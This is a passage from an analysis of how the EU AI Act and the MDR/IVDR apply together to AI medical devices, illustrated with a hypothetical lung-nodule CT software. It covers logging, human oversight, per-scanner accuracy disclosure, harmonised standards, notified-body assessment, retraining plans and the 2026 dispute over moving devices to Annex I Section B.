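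Human oversight is more difficult for a device that acts directly on the patient, because a stop button can be dangerous. The MDCG gives the example of a surgical robot that a healthcare professional supervises and can override to varying degrees. It adds that a highly autonomous surgical device should not let people intervene in critical parts of an operation if doing so would leave the patient at risk.

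The MDCG suggests treating oversight as a risk management measure, with the usual order of priority. The manufacturer first makes the design safe, then adds protective measures such as alarms, and finally provides safety information. On this view, instructing radiologists in the manual to stay alert is a poor substitute for a control the manufacturer could have built in.

### Automatic logs

Under Article 12, a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must help identify risks and substantial modifications, support post-market monitoring and let the deployer monitor the system's operation.

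The questionnaire does not ask about such logs. Section 7.2 asks what information the manufacturer will collect to check whether field data still resemble the training data, and whether the manufacturer looks for drift (a gradual change in the data or in what they mean). A manufacturer could answer both questions with a yearly survey of hospitals, which would not satisfy Article 12. The version-control questions in sections 6.3.4 and 6.4.4 concern how the model is made rather than how it behaves in a hospital.

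The MDCG also connects logs with bias, since records from actual use can reveal bias that the manufacturer did not find before sale. The logging gap is worth closing early because logging requires changes to the software, whereas the manufacturer can fill many of the other gaps with an analysis or a paragraph in the instructions.

### Hypothetical example: a weak result on one scanner

Suppose that the manufacturer tests the nodule software on 200 confirmed nodules from two models of CT scanner. All figures are invented.

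| Scanner | Nodules found | Sensitivity | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 170 of 180 | 94% | 90% to 97% |
| B | 14 of 20 | 70% | 48% to 85% |
| Both | 184 of 200 | 92% | 87% to 95% |

The Wilson interval is a standard measure of the uncertainty in a proportion and is suitable for small samples. If the software finds a share p of n nodules, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence, the interval is

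(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n).

For scanner B, p is 0.7 and n is 20, which gives 0.67 ± 0.19. The calculation assumes that the nodules are independent. If several came from the same patient, the true uncertainty would be greater.

The manufacturer cannot say how poor the performance on scanner B is, but the gap between the scanners is probably not due to chance, because their intervals do not overlap. The overall figure of 92% also depends on the mix of scanners, since 90% of the nodules came from scanner A. A hospital with equal numbers of nodules from each scanner could expect about 82%, and one with only scanner B about 70%.

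**Data governance.** The questionnaire asks for separate results by feature (section 6.4.3) and about confidence intervals (section 6.4.4), so good answers would reveal the gap. Article 10(2)(h) requires the manufacturer to identify relevant gaps in the data and ways of addressing them. The manufacturer should check whether scanner B was also rare in the training data and collect more scans. If the test included 200 nodules from scanner B and the same share were found, the interval would narrow to between 63% and 76%.

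The scanner may not be the cause. If all the scans from scanner B came from one hospital, that hospital's patients might differ from the others. The manufacturer could first scan a phantom (a test object with artificial nodules) on both machines. If the phantom showed no difference between the machines, the manufacturer might need to compare patients by ethnic origin, and Article 4a would then apply. The phantom test would also help to show that other data were not enough.

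**Transparency.** If the instructions give only the 92%, they hide a known circumstance that affects accuracy, contrary to Article 13(3)(b)(ii). The duty to report performance for specific groups of people does not directly apply, because a scanner model is not a group of people. The instructions could read:

> In our test, the software found 170 of 180 nodules (94%) on scanner A and 14 of 20 (70%) on scanner B. The result for scanner B is uncertain (95% interval 48% to 85%). On scans from scanner B, the absence of marks is not reliable evidence that there are no nodules.

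Disclosure does not make the performance acceptable. If the manufacturer set a criterion above 70% before the test, it should exclude scanner B from the intended purpose and make the software reject that scanner's images until the model improves.

**Human oversight.** If the manufacturer keeps scanner B, the software can read the scanner model from the image file and show a warning. The usability test should then check whether radiologists search these scans as carefully as they would without the software. The hospital also needs a setting to switch the software off for scanner B alone. No item in the questionnaire would prompt the manufacturer to provide this setting.

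After sale, the manufacturer could compare the two scanners again using logs of the scanner model, the software version and the marks that radiologists add or delete. The logs would not show nodules that both the software and the radiologist missed, so the manufacturer would also need follow-up data from some patients.

### Which standards exist

A harmonised standard would give manufacturers a recognised way to meet these duties. The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists ten areas in which the Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write standards, including datasets, logging, transparency and human oversight. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced a standard for quality management systems, the first to support the AI Act. It took effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Harmonised standard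 on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*.

The standards for Articles 10, 12, 13 and 14 are still missing:

| Subject | Standard | Latest known stage |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of datasets (Article 10) | prEN 18284 | Under development |
| Bias (Article 10) | prEN 18283 | Under development |
| Logging (Article 12) | prEN 18229-1 | Draft out for enquiry in May 2026 |
| Transparency (Article 13) | prEN 18229-2 | Under development |
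| Human oversight (Article 14) | prEN 18229-3 | Under development |
| Quality management (Article 17) | EN 18286:2026 | Harmonised since October 2026 |

The entries for bias, transparency and human oversight follow a list by Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government website, and the entry for datasets follows *Artificial Intelligence*, a project page by DIN, the German standards institute. Standards work on logging is further along. Besides the European draft, an international standard, ISO/IEC 24970, had reached its final draft by June 2026, according to *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026).

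To save time, CEN and CENELEC decided to skip the final vote on a standard if the enquiry among their members is positive. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), they then leave comments from the enquiry for the next version. Manufacturers may therefore have to work with first editions that have known weaknesses.

The bias standard may not settle how large a difference between groups is acceptable. Davenport, who leads the responsible working group, outlined a draft in *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act*. The draft included a process for assessing bias in datasets and methods for reducing it in raw data and labels. Davenport wrote "help welcomed" beside the heading on measures of bias.

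Until the harmonised standards are ready, the manufacturer has to justify its own methods. Article 17(1)(e) requires the quality management system to set out how the manufacturer will comply where harmonised standards do not cover a requirement. The general AI standards in the questionnaire's references, such as the ISO/IEC 5259 series on data quality, can support that justification, but applying them does not give a presumption of conformity with the AI Act.

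The duties themselves could also become lighter. The new Article 2(13) requires the Commission to specify by 2 August 2027 where it will limit AI Act requirements because device law already gives equal or better protection. The MDR and IVDR are least likely to offer equivalent protection on logs, override controls and fundamental rights, so manufacturers would be unwise to delay work in these areas in the hope of relief.

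## How a notified body assesses one device under two laws

A high-risk device has to meet the requirements of the AI Act as well as those of the MDR or IVDR, and its notified body needs a designation under each law. One notified body checks both sets of requirements during the MDR or IVDR assessment. The manufacturer of the lung-nodule software therefore has more to prove in that assessment but does not have to go through a second one.

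### The procedure in Article 43(3)

The European Union rewrote Article 43(3) of the AI Act in 2026. Under the new text, the manufacturer follows the conformity assessment that the MDR or IVDR prescribes for the device's class, and the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems "shall be part of that assessment". The notified body also assesses the quality management system against Article 17 of the AI Act and applies parts of its Annex VII, which describes how notified bodies examine AI systems.

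The original article listed only the Annex VII points on technical documentation, and MDCG 2025-6 still gives that shorter list. The amendment added the assessment and later surveillance of the quality management system. Recital 18 describes this as a technical correction to match the duties that manufacturers already had under Article 16.

The new text covers devices that also appear in Annex III, such as triage software sold to hospitals. Manufacturers of these devices follow only the MDR or IVDR procedure, as the MDCG had already advised.

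### What Annex VII adds

These are the points that apply to medical devices:

- **Point 3:** The application must include the documentation of the quality management system and the technical documentation of every AI system under it. The manufacturer must also tell the notified body about intended changes to the quality management system.
- **Point 4.3:** The notified body gets full access to the training, validation and testing data, where relevant and only as far as its task requires. Remote access is possible.
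- **Point 4.4:** The notified body may demand more evidence or more tests. If the manufacturer's tests do not satisfy it, it carries out its own.
- **Point 4.5:** The notified body gets access to the trained model and its parameters, but only if this is necessary, all other reasonable means have failed and it gives reasons for its request. The law on trade secrets and intellectual property still applies.
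- **Point 4.6, fifth paragraph:** If the training data do not meet the requirements, the manufacturer must retrain the system before applying again. The refusal has to explain what was wrong with the data.
- **Point 5:** The notified body audits the quality management system periodically and may visit the places where the company designs, develops and tests its AI.

A notified body can already ask for further tests under Annex IX of the MDR, so the AI Act's main additions are access to the data and, as a last resort, to the model. The Commission's proposal for the 2026 amendment left the points on data out of Article 43(3). BSI (2026), a group that includes a notified body, asked the legislators to restore them, and the final text includes them.

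In the earlier example, the nodule software found only 14 of 20 nodules on scans from scanner B. An assessor seeing this would probably first ask for more test scans under point 4.4. If the assessor also suspects that some patients appear in both the training and the test data, they can check the data sets themselves under point 4.3. They are unlikely to need to examine the model itself, because they can learn a good deal by running the finished software on new scans.

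The manufacturer should ensure that its contracts with hospitals allow this access. If a hospital supplied scans on condition that nobody outside the company would see them, that condition could delay the assessment. Sensitive data used to detect bias presents a similar difficulty, because Article 4a forbids access by "other parties" and does not exempt notified bodies. The manufacturer could keep patients' ethnic origin in a separate file and show the assessor the results for each group, but no guidance confirms that this is enough.

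Article 43(3) does not refer to the paragraphs of Annex VII under which a notified body issues a separate AI Act certificate. The manufacturer therefore seems to receive one certificate, issued under the MDR or IVDR and based on the requirements of both laws.

### One set of files

Article 8(2) lets the manufacturer build the AI Act's testing, reporting and documentation into what it already has under device law. For the technical documentation this is compulsory, while for the other files it is a choice:

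| Existing file | What the AI Act adds | Combining the files |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation | Design choices, data governance, computing resources, oversight measures, planned changes | Compulsory: Article 11(2) |
| Quality management system | Procedures for data management, record-keeping and a strategy for complying with the AI Act | Optional: Article 17(3) |
| Risk management file | Risks to fundamental rights; risks from biased data | Optional: Article 9(10) |
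| Post-market surveillance plan | Continued compliance with the AI Act; interaction with other AI systems, where relevant | Optional: Article 72(4) |

One risk management file is probably better than two, because a change that reduces one risk can increase another, and a team with two files may not notice. EN ISO 14971 defines harm as injury to people or damage to property or the environment, which does not include discrimination. Before adding risks of this kind to its existing file, the manufacturer has to widen its definition of harm and decide how to rate the severity of a violation of rights.

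A short index can also help the assessor find the evidence for Articles 9 to 15 and 17 by listing the document and section for each. The answers to the questionnaire can go in the same index.

Small and medium-sized companies, and somewhat larger "small mid-caps", may use a simplified form, which the Commission must provide, for the AI Act's part of the technical documentation. Notified bodies must accept this form. The Commission must also give manufacturers guidance on the post-market monitoring plan, including a voluntary template, by 2 September 2027. Before the amendment, a binding template was due in February 2026.

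### Which files the notified body reads

Before it issues a certificate, the notified body examines at least one representative device for each generic device group in MDR Class IIb and IVDR Class C, and for each category of devices in MDR Class IIa and IVDR Class B. The MDCG also applies these sampling rules to high-risk AI. If the nodule software is the company's only product, the notified body examines that software. If the company sells four similar programs in Class IIb, the notified body may certify all four after reading the file for one.

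The MDCG gave its answer on sampling before the amendment added point 3 of Annex VII, which requires the manufacturer to submit the technical documentation of every AI system. This does not oblige the notified body to examine every file, so the answer probably still holds, but the manufacturer needs all four files ready when applying.

### Retraining the nodule model

A device that has passed its assessment needs a new one under the AI Act if it undergoes a "substantial modification". Article 3(23), which Osborne Clarke reprints, defines this as a change after sale that the manufacturer did not plan in the initial conformity assessment and that either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or modifies the intended purpose. The MDCG stresses that this concept is separate from the rules on changes in the MDR and IVDR. A manufacturer therefore has to check each change under both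 the AI Act and the applicable device regulation.

Suppose the company wants to retrain its network:

| Change | Under the AI Act | Under the MDR |
|---|---|---|
| New scans, same purpose, within a plan that the notified body has assessed | Not a substantial modification | Possibly no approval needed |
| New scans, same purpose, no plan | Substantial if it affects compliance with the requirements | Approval needed if it could affect safety or performance |
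| The software now also estimates whether a nodule is cancerous | Substantial, because the purpose is new | New assessment, perhaps in Class III |

The unplanned retraining is the hardest to judge. New training data always bear on Article 10, and retraining changes the model's accuracy, which bears on Article 15. Almost every retraining is a substantial modification if any effect on these requirements counts, but very few are if only a loss of compliance counts. The Commission has to issue guidelines on this, and the MDCG says they will then need to be interpreted for medical devices.

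A plan avoids much of the problem. According to the MDCG, it must specify the changes clearly, state the expected performance and explain how the manufacturer will validate each new version. It belongs in both the technical documentation and the change management procedure. For the nodule software it might read (all figures are invented):

> Once a year we may retrain the network on new chest CT scans from the scanner models named in the intended purpose. The architecture and the labelling procedure stay the same. We test each new version on 1,000 scans that the developers cannot see, and we replace 200 of these every year. We release the version only if it finds at least 90% of nodules overall and 85% on each scanner model, with no more than 1.5 false marks per scan. Otherwise, hospitals keep the current version.

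Replacing some of the test scans matters because a company that uses the same test year after year gradually learns to pass it.

The table entry is "possibly" because the nodule model is locked. The MDCG states that planned changes do not count as changes to the certified device under Annex IX of the MDR, but its answer is about systems that continue to learn after sale. Article 3(23) of the AI Act is not limited to such systems, so the plan should work for a locked model under that Act. It is less clear whether the plan also works under the MDR, so the manufacturer should get the notified body's view in writing. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum was preparing guidance on such plans in 2025, and the MDCG expected future EU guidance to build on it.

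On devices already on the market, MDCG 2025-6 is out of date, because it still treats every individual copy as a separate product.

### Which notified bodies may do this

A notified body designated under the MDR or IVDR may check devices against the AI Act before it is designated under that Act, but only if its existing notification shows that the authorities have assessed it against four paragraphs of Article 31. Paragraphs 4 and 5 require independence from manufacturers, and paragraphs 10 and 11 require competence, including permanent staff who know the relevant types of AI and the Act's requirements.

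Notified bodies should have little trouble meeting the AI Act's rules on independence, since device law has similar ones. It is less certain that they meet its rules on competence. An authority that designated a body in 2020 could not have tested its staff's knowledge of the 2024 Act at that time, although it may have done so in a later reassessment.

These bodies must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. Recital 18 describes their power to assess devices under the Act as lasting for 18 months from 27 July 2026, so it would end in late January 2028, but Article 43(3) sets no end date for it. The high-risk rules for devices only start to apply in August 2028. If a body applied on the last day and was still waiting for a decision when the rules began, it could assess devices under the article's wording but not under the recital's.

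The article should prevail, because a recital can help interpret a provision but cannot add a time limit to it. But the new Annex XIV also limits these assessments to bodies designated under the AI Act, and no court has resolved the conflict. Manufacturers should ask their notified body whether it has applied for designation and when it expects a decision.

Article 28(8) provides for a single application and a unified assessment under both laws, but only where device law provides for such a procedure. Either way, existing certificates and documents can support the application. A body that works under several product laws has to apply only once.

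The designation also has a scope, which Annex XIV expresses in codes. For the nodule software the notified body needs two:

- **AIP 0111** covers AI systems under the MDR. The equivalent for the IVDR is AIP 0112.
- **AIH 0204** covers machine learning that processes images and video.

If the company added a language model that drafts the radiologist's report, the notified body would also need AIH 0301, for generative AI.

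In Germany, the Central Authority of the Länder for Health Protection (ZLG) designates notified bodies under the MDR and IVDR. Under Article 28(9), the authority responsible for device law also handles the single application unless the country appoints a different authority for the AI Act.

According to *Simplification* (2025), a position paper by the German medical technology association BVMed, 51 notified bodies were designated under the MDR in October 2025, and almost all of them could assess medical software. This figure does not show how many will be able to assess AI under the AI Act. In March 2026, BVMed's *AI Omnibus and MDR Revision* (2026) still described the Act's national authorities and notified bodies as pending. Manufacturers can check the current position in the Commission's NANDO database, which lists notified bodies by law.

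### The dispute over duplication

Annex I of the AI Act lists product laws in two sections. The MDR and IVDR are in Section A, so the AI Act's requirements apply directly to devices. Most of these requirements do not apply directly to products in Section B, such as cars and aircraft. Instead, the EU writes corresponding requirements into the laws for those products.

On 26 March 2026 the European Parliament voted to move all the Section A laws to Section B, by a large majority according to Medical Device Network. *EU “Digital Omnibus on AI”* (2026), a summary by the Portuguese innovation institute IPN, explains that under that change the MDR and IVDR assessment would have become the main route, with only selected AI Act provisions applying directly.

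MedTech Europe, the industry's European association, supported the move. In *Smarter regulation, not deregulation*, Olbrechts (2026) argued on its behalf that a separate conformity pathway for the AI would repeat existing work without adding a meaningful safety check. For example, a company that makes AI software for detecting cancer in tissue samples must already prove clinical validity and monitor the product after sale. He overstates the problem, because Article 43(3) does not create a separate pathway. He makes a better argument when he says that the AI's risk to the patient is inseparable from the device. The two definitions of a change show how awkward it can be to apply two laws to one product.

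Opponents doubted that the safeguards would survive the move. Health Action International's *Medical AI at Risk* (2026) warned that devices would keep the high-risk label but "no longer be subject to meaningful high-risk obligations". The organisation did not think copying the requirements into device law would solve this. CPME (2026), which represents European doctors, argued that Article 8(2) already simplifies matters and that stable legislation with more guidance would serve the sector better.

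Olbrechts conceded that there could be a period in which neither regime clearly applied, and that not all notified bodies had the necessary AI skills. He proposed writing specific requirements into the MDR and IVDR quickly, with clear dates. Whether the move would weaken protection therefore depends largely on when those requirements take effect and how closely they follow the AI Act.

*European Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), by Team-NB, which represents notified bodies, raised concerns about the tight timetable and welcomed a coordinated approach to designation among member states. In October 2025 Team-NB (2025) told the Commission that frequent rule changes left companies unevenly prepared, which made assessments expensive. Taylor (2025), in *Euro Roundup*, reported Team-NB's warning that a shortage of notified bodies could "massively hinder" AI regulation. Team-NB's *MDR/IVDR revision*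 (2026) supported more predictable procedures but opposed reducing scrutiny of devices. Notified bodies earn their income from assessments, so they have an interest in preserving that scrutiny, while manufacturers have an interest in reducing it.

Parliament and the Council failed to reach a deal on 28 April 2026 but succeeded in the night of 6 to 7 May. The Council, which represents the member states, had wanted to keep both sets of requirements, and its position prevailed, according to MedTech Europe's *AI Act deal lands* (2026). Machinery moved to Section B, but medical devices stayed in Section A. The manufacturers got a later start date, a narrower definition of "safety component" and what MedTech Europe's *Reaction to the provisional agreement on the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) called a potential mechanism to limit some requirements.

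### Which duties the Commission may limit

That mechanism is Article 2(13), which lets the Commission limit AI Act duties where device law already gives equivalent protection. The Commission must set out these limits by 2 August 2027 in delegated acts (detailed rules that supplement a law), naming the high-risk systems and the conditions. It can limit only the duties in Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25, and it must not lower the overall level of protection.

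The two laws' rules on record retention look easy to reconcile. The AI Act requires manufacturers to keep the technical documentation for ten years, and the MDR requires at least ten, or fifteen for implants. Risk management is harder because Article 9 of the AI Act also covers risks to fundamental rights. The Commission might limit how Article 9 applies to health and safety risks and leave it in place for other risks.

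Article 43 is not on the list, so the Commission cannot use this power to remove the Annex VII checks or the need for a designation. Parliament and the Council have three months to object to a delegated act, and either can extend this by another three. If the Commission acts on the last possible day, manufacturers may not know whether the act will take effect until February 2028, six months before the rules apply.

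The Commission must also publish guidelines by 1 August 2027 on combining documentation, risk management and quality management under Articles 8(2), 9(10) and 17(3). These should show what a combined file may look like, but they will not relieve manufacturers of any duty.

### The proposal to move devices to Section B

The dispute continues in the proposed revision of the MDR and IVDR. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (COM(2025) 1023), dated 16 December 2025, would change device law, and its Article 4 would also move the MDR and IVDR from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's Annex I.

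Parliament's public health committee voted on the revision on 3 December 2026. It largely kept the Commission's text, with some changes, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament's public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. That day the TÜV-Verband, the association of German technical inspection companies, warned that exemptions from the AI Act could create new risks for patients, which suggests that the committee kept the move out of Section A in some form. Before the proposal can become law, Parliament must still agree on it with the Council, which insisted on keeping devices in Section A seven months ago.

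If the move becomes law, AI devices that need a notified body would still be classified as high-risk, but under Article 2(2) only a few provisions of the AI Act would apply to them directly, mainly the classification rule, real-world testing and the articles that amend other laws. The data, logging and oversight requirements would apply to manufacturers only to the extent that device law repeated them. Notified bodies would not need an AI Act designation for devices, and they would lose their Annex VII access to data and models unless the MDR and IVDR granted it.

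The amendment obliges the Commission to write the AI requirements into the machinery law in time for them to apply by 2 August 2028, when the high-risk rules would otherwise have started. A similar deadline for medical devices could avoid a gap in the rules. Without one, the manufacturer could start selling the nodule software after that date with no specific legal duty to make it keep logs or let a radiologist override it.
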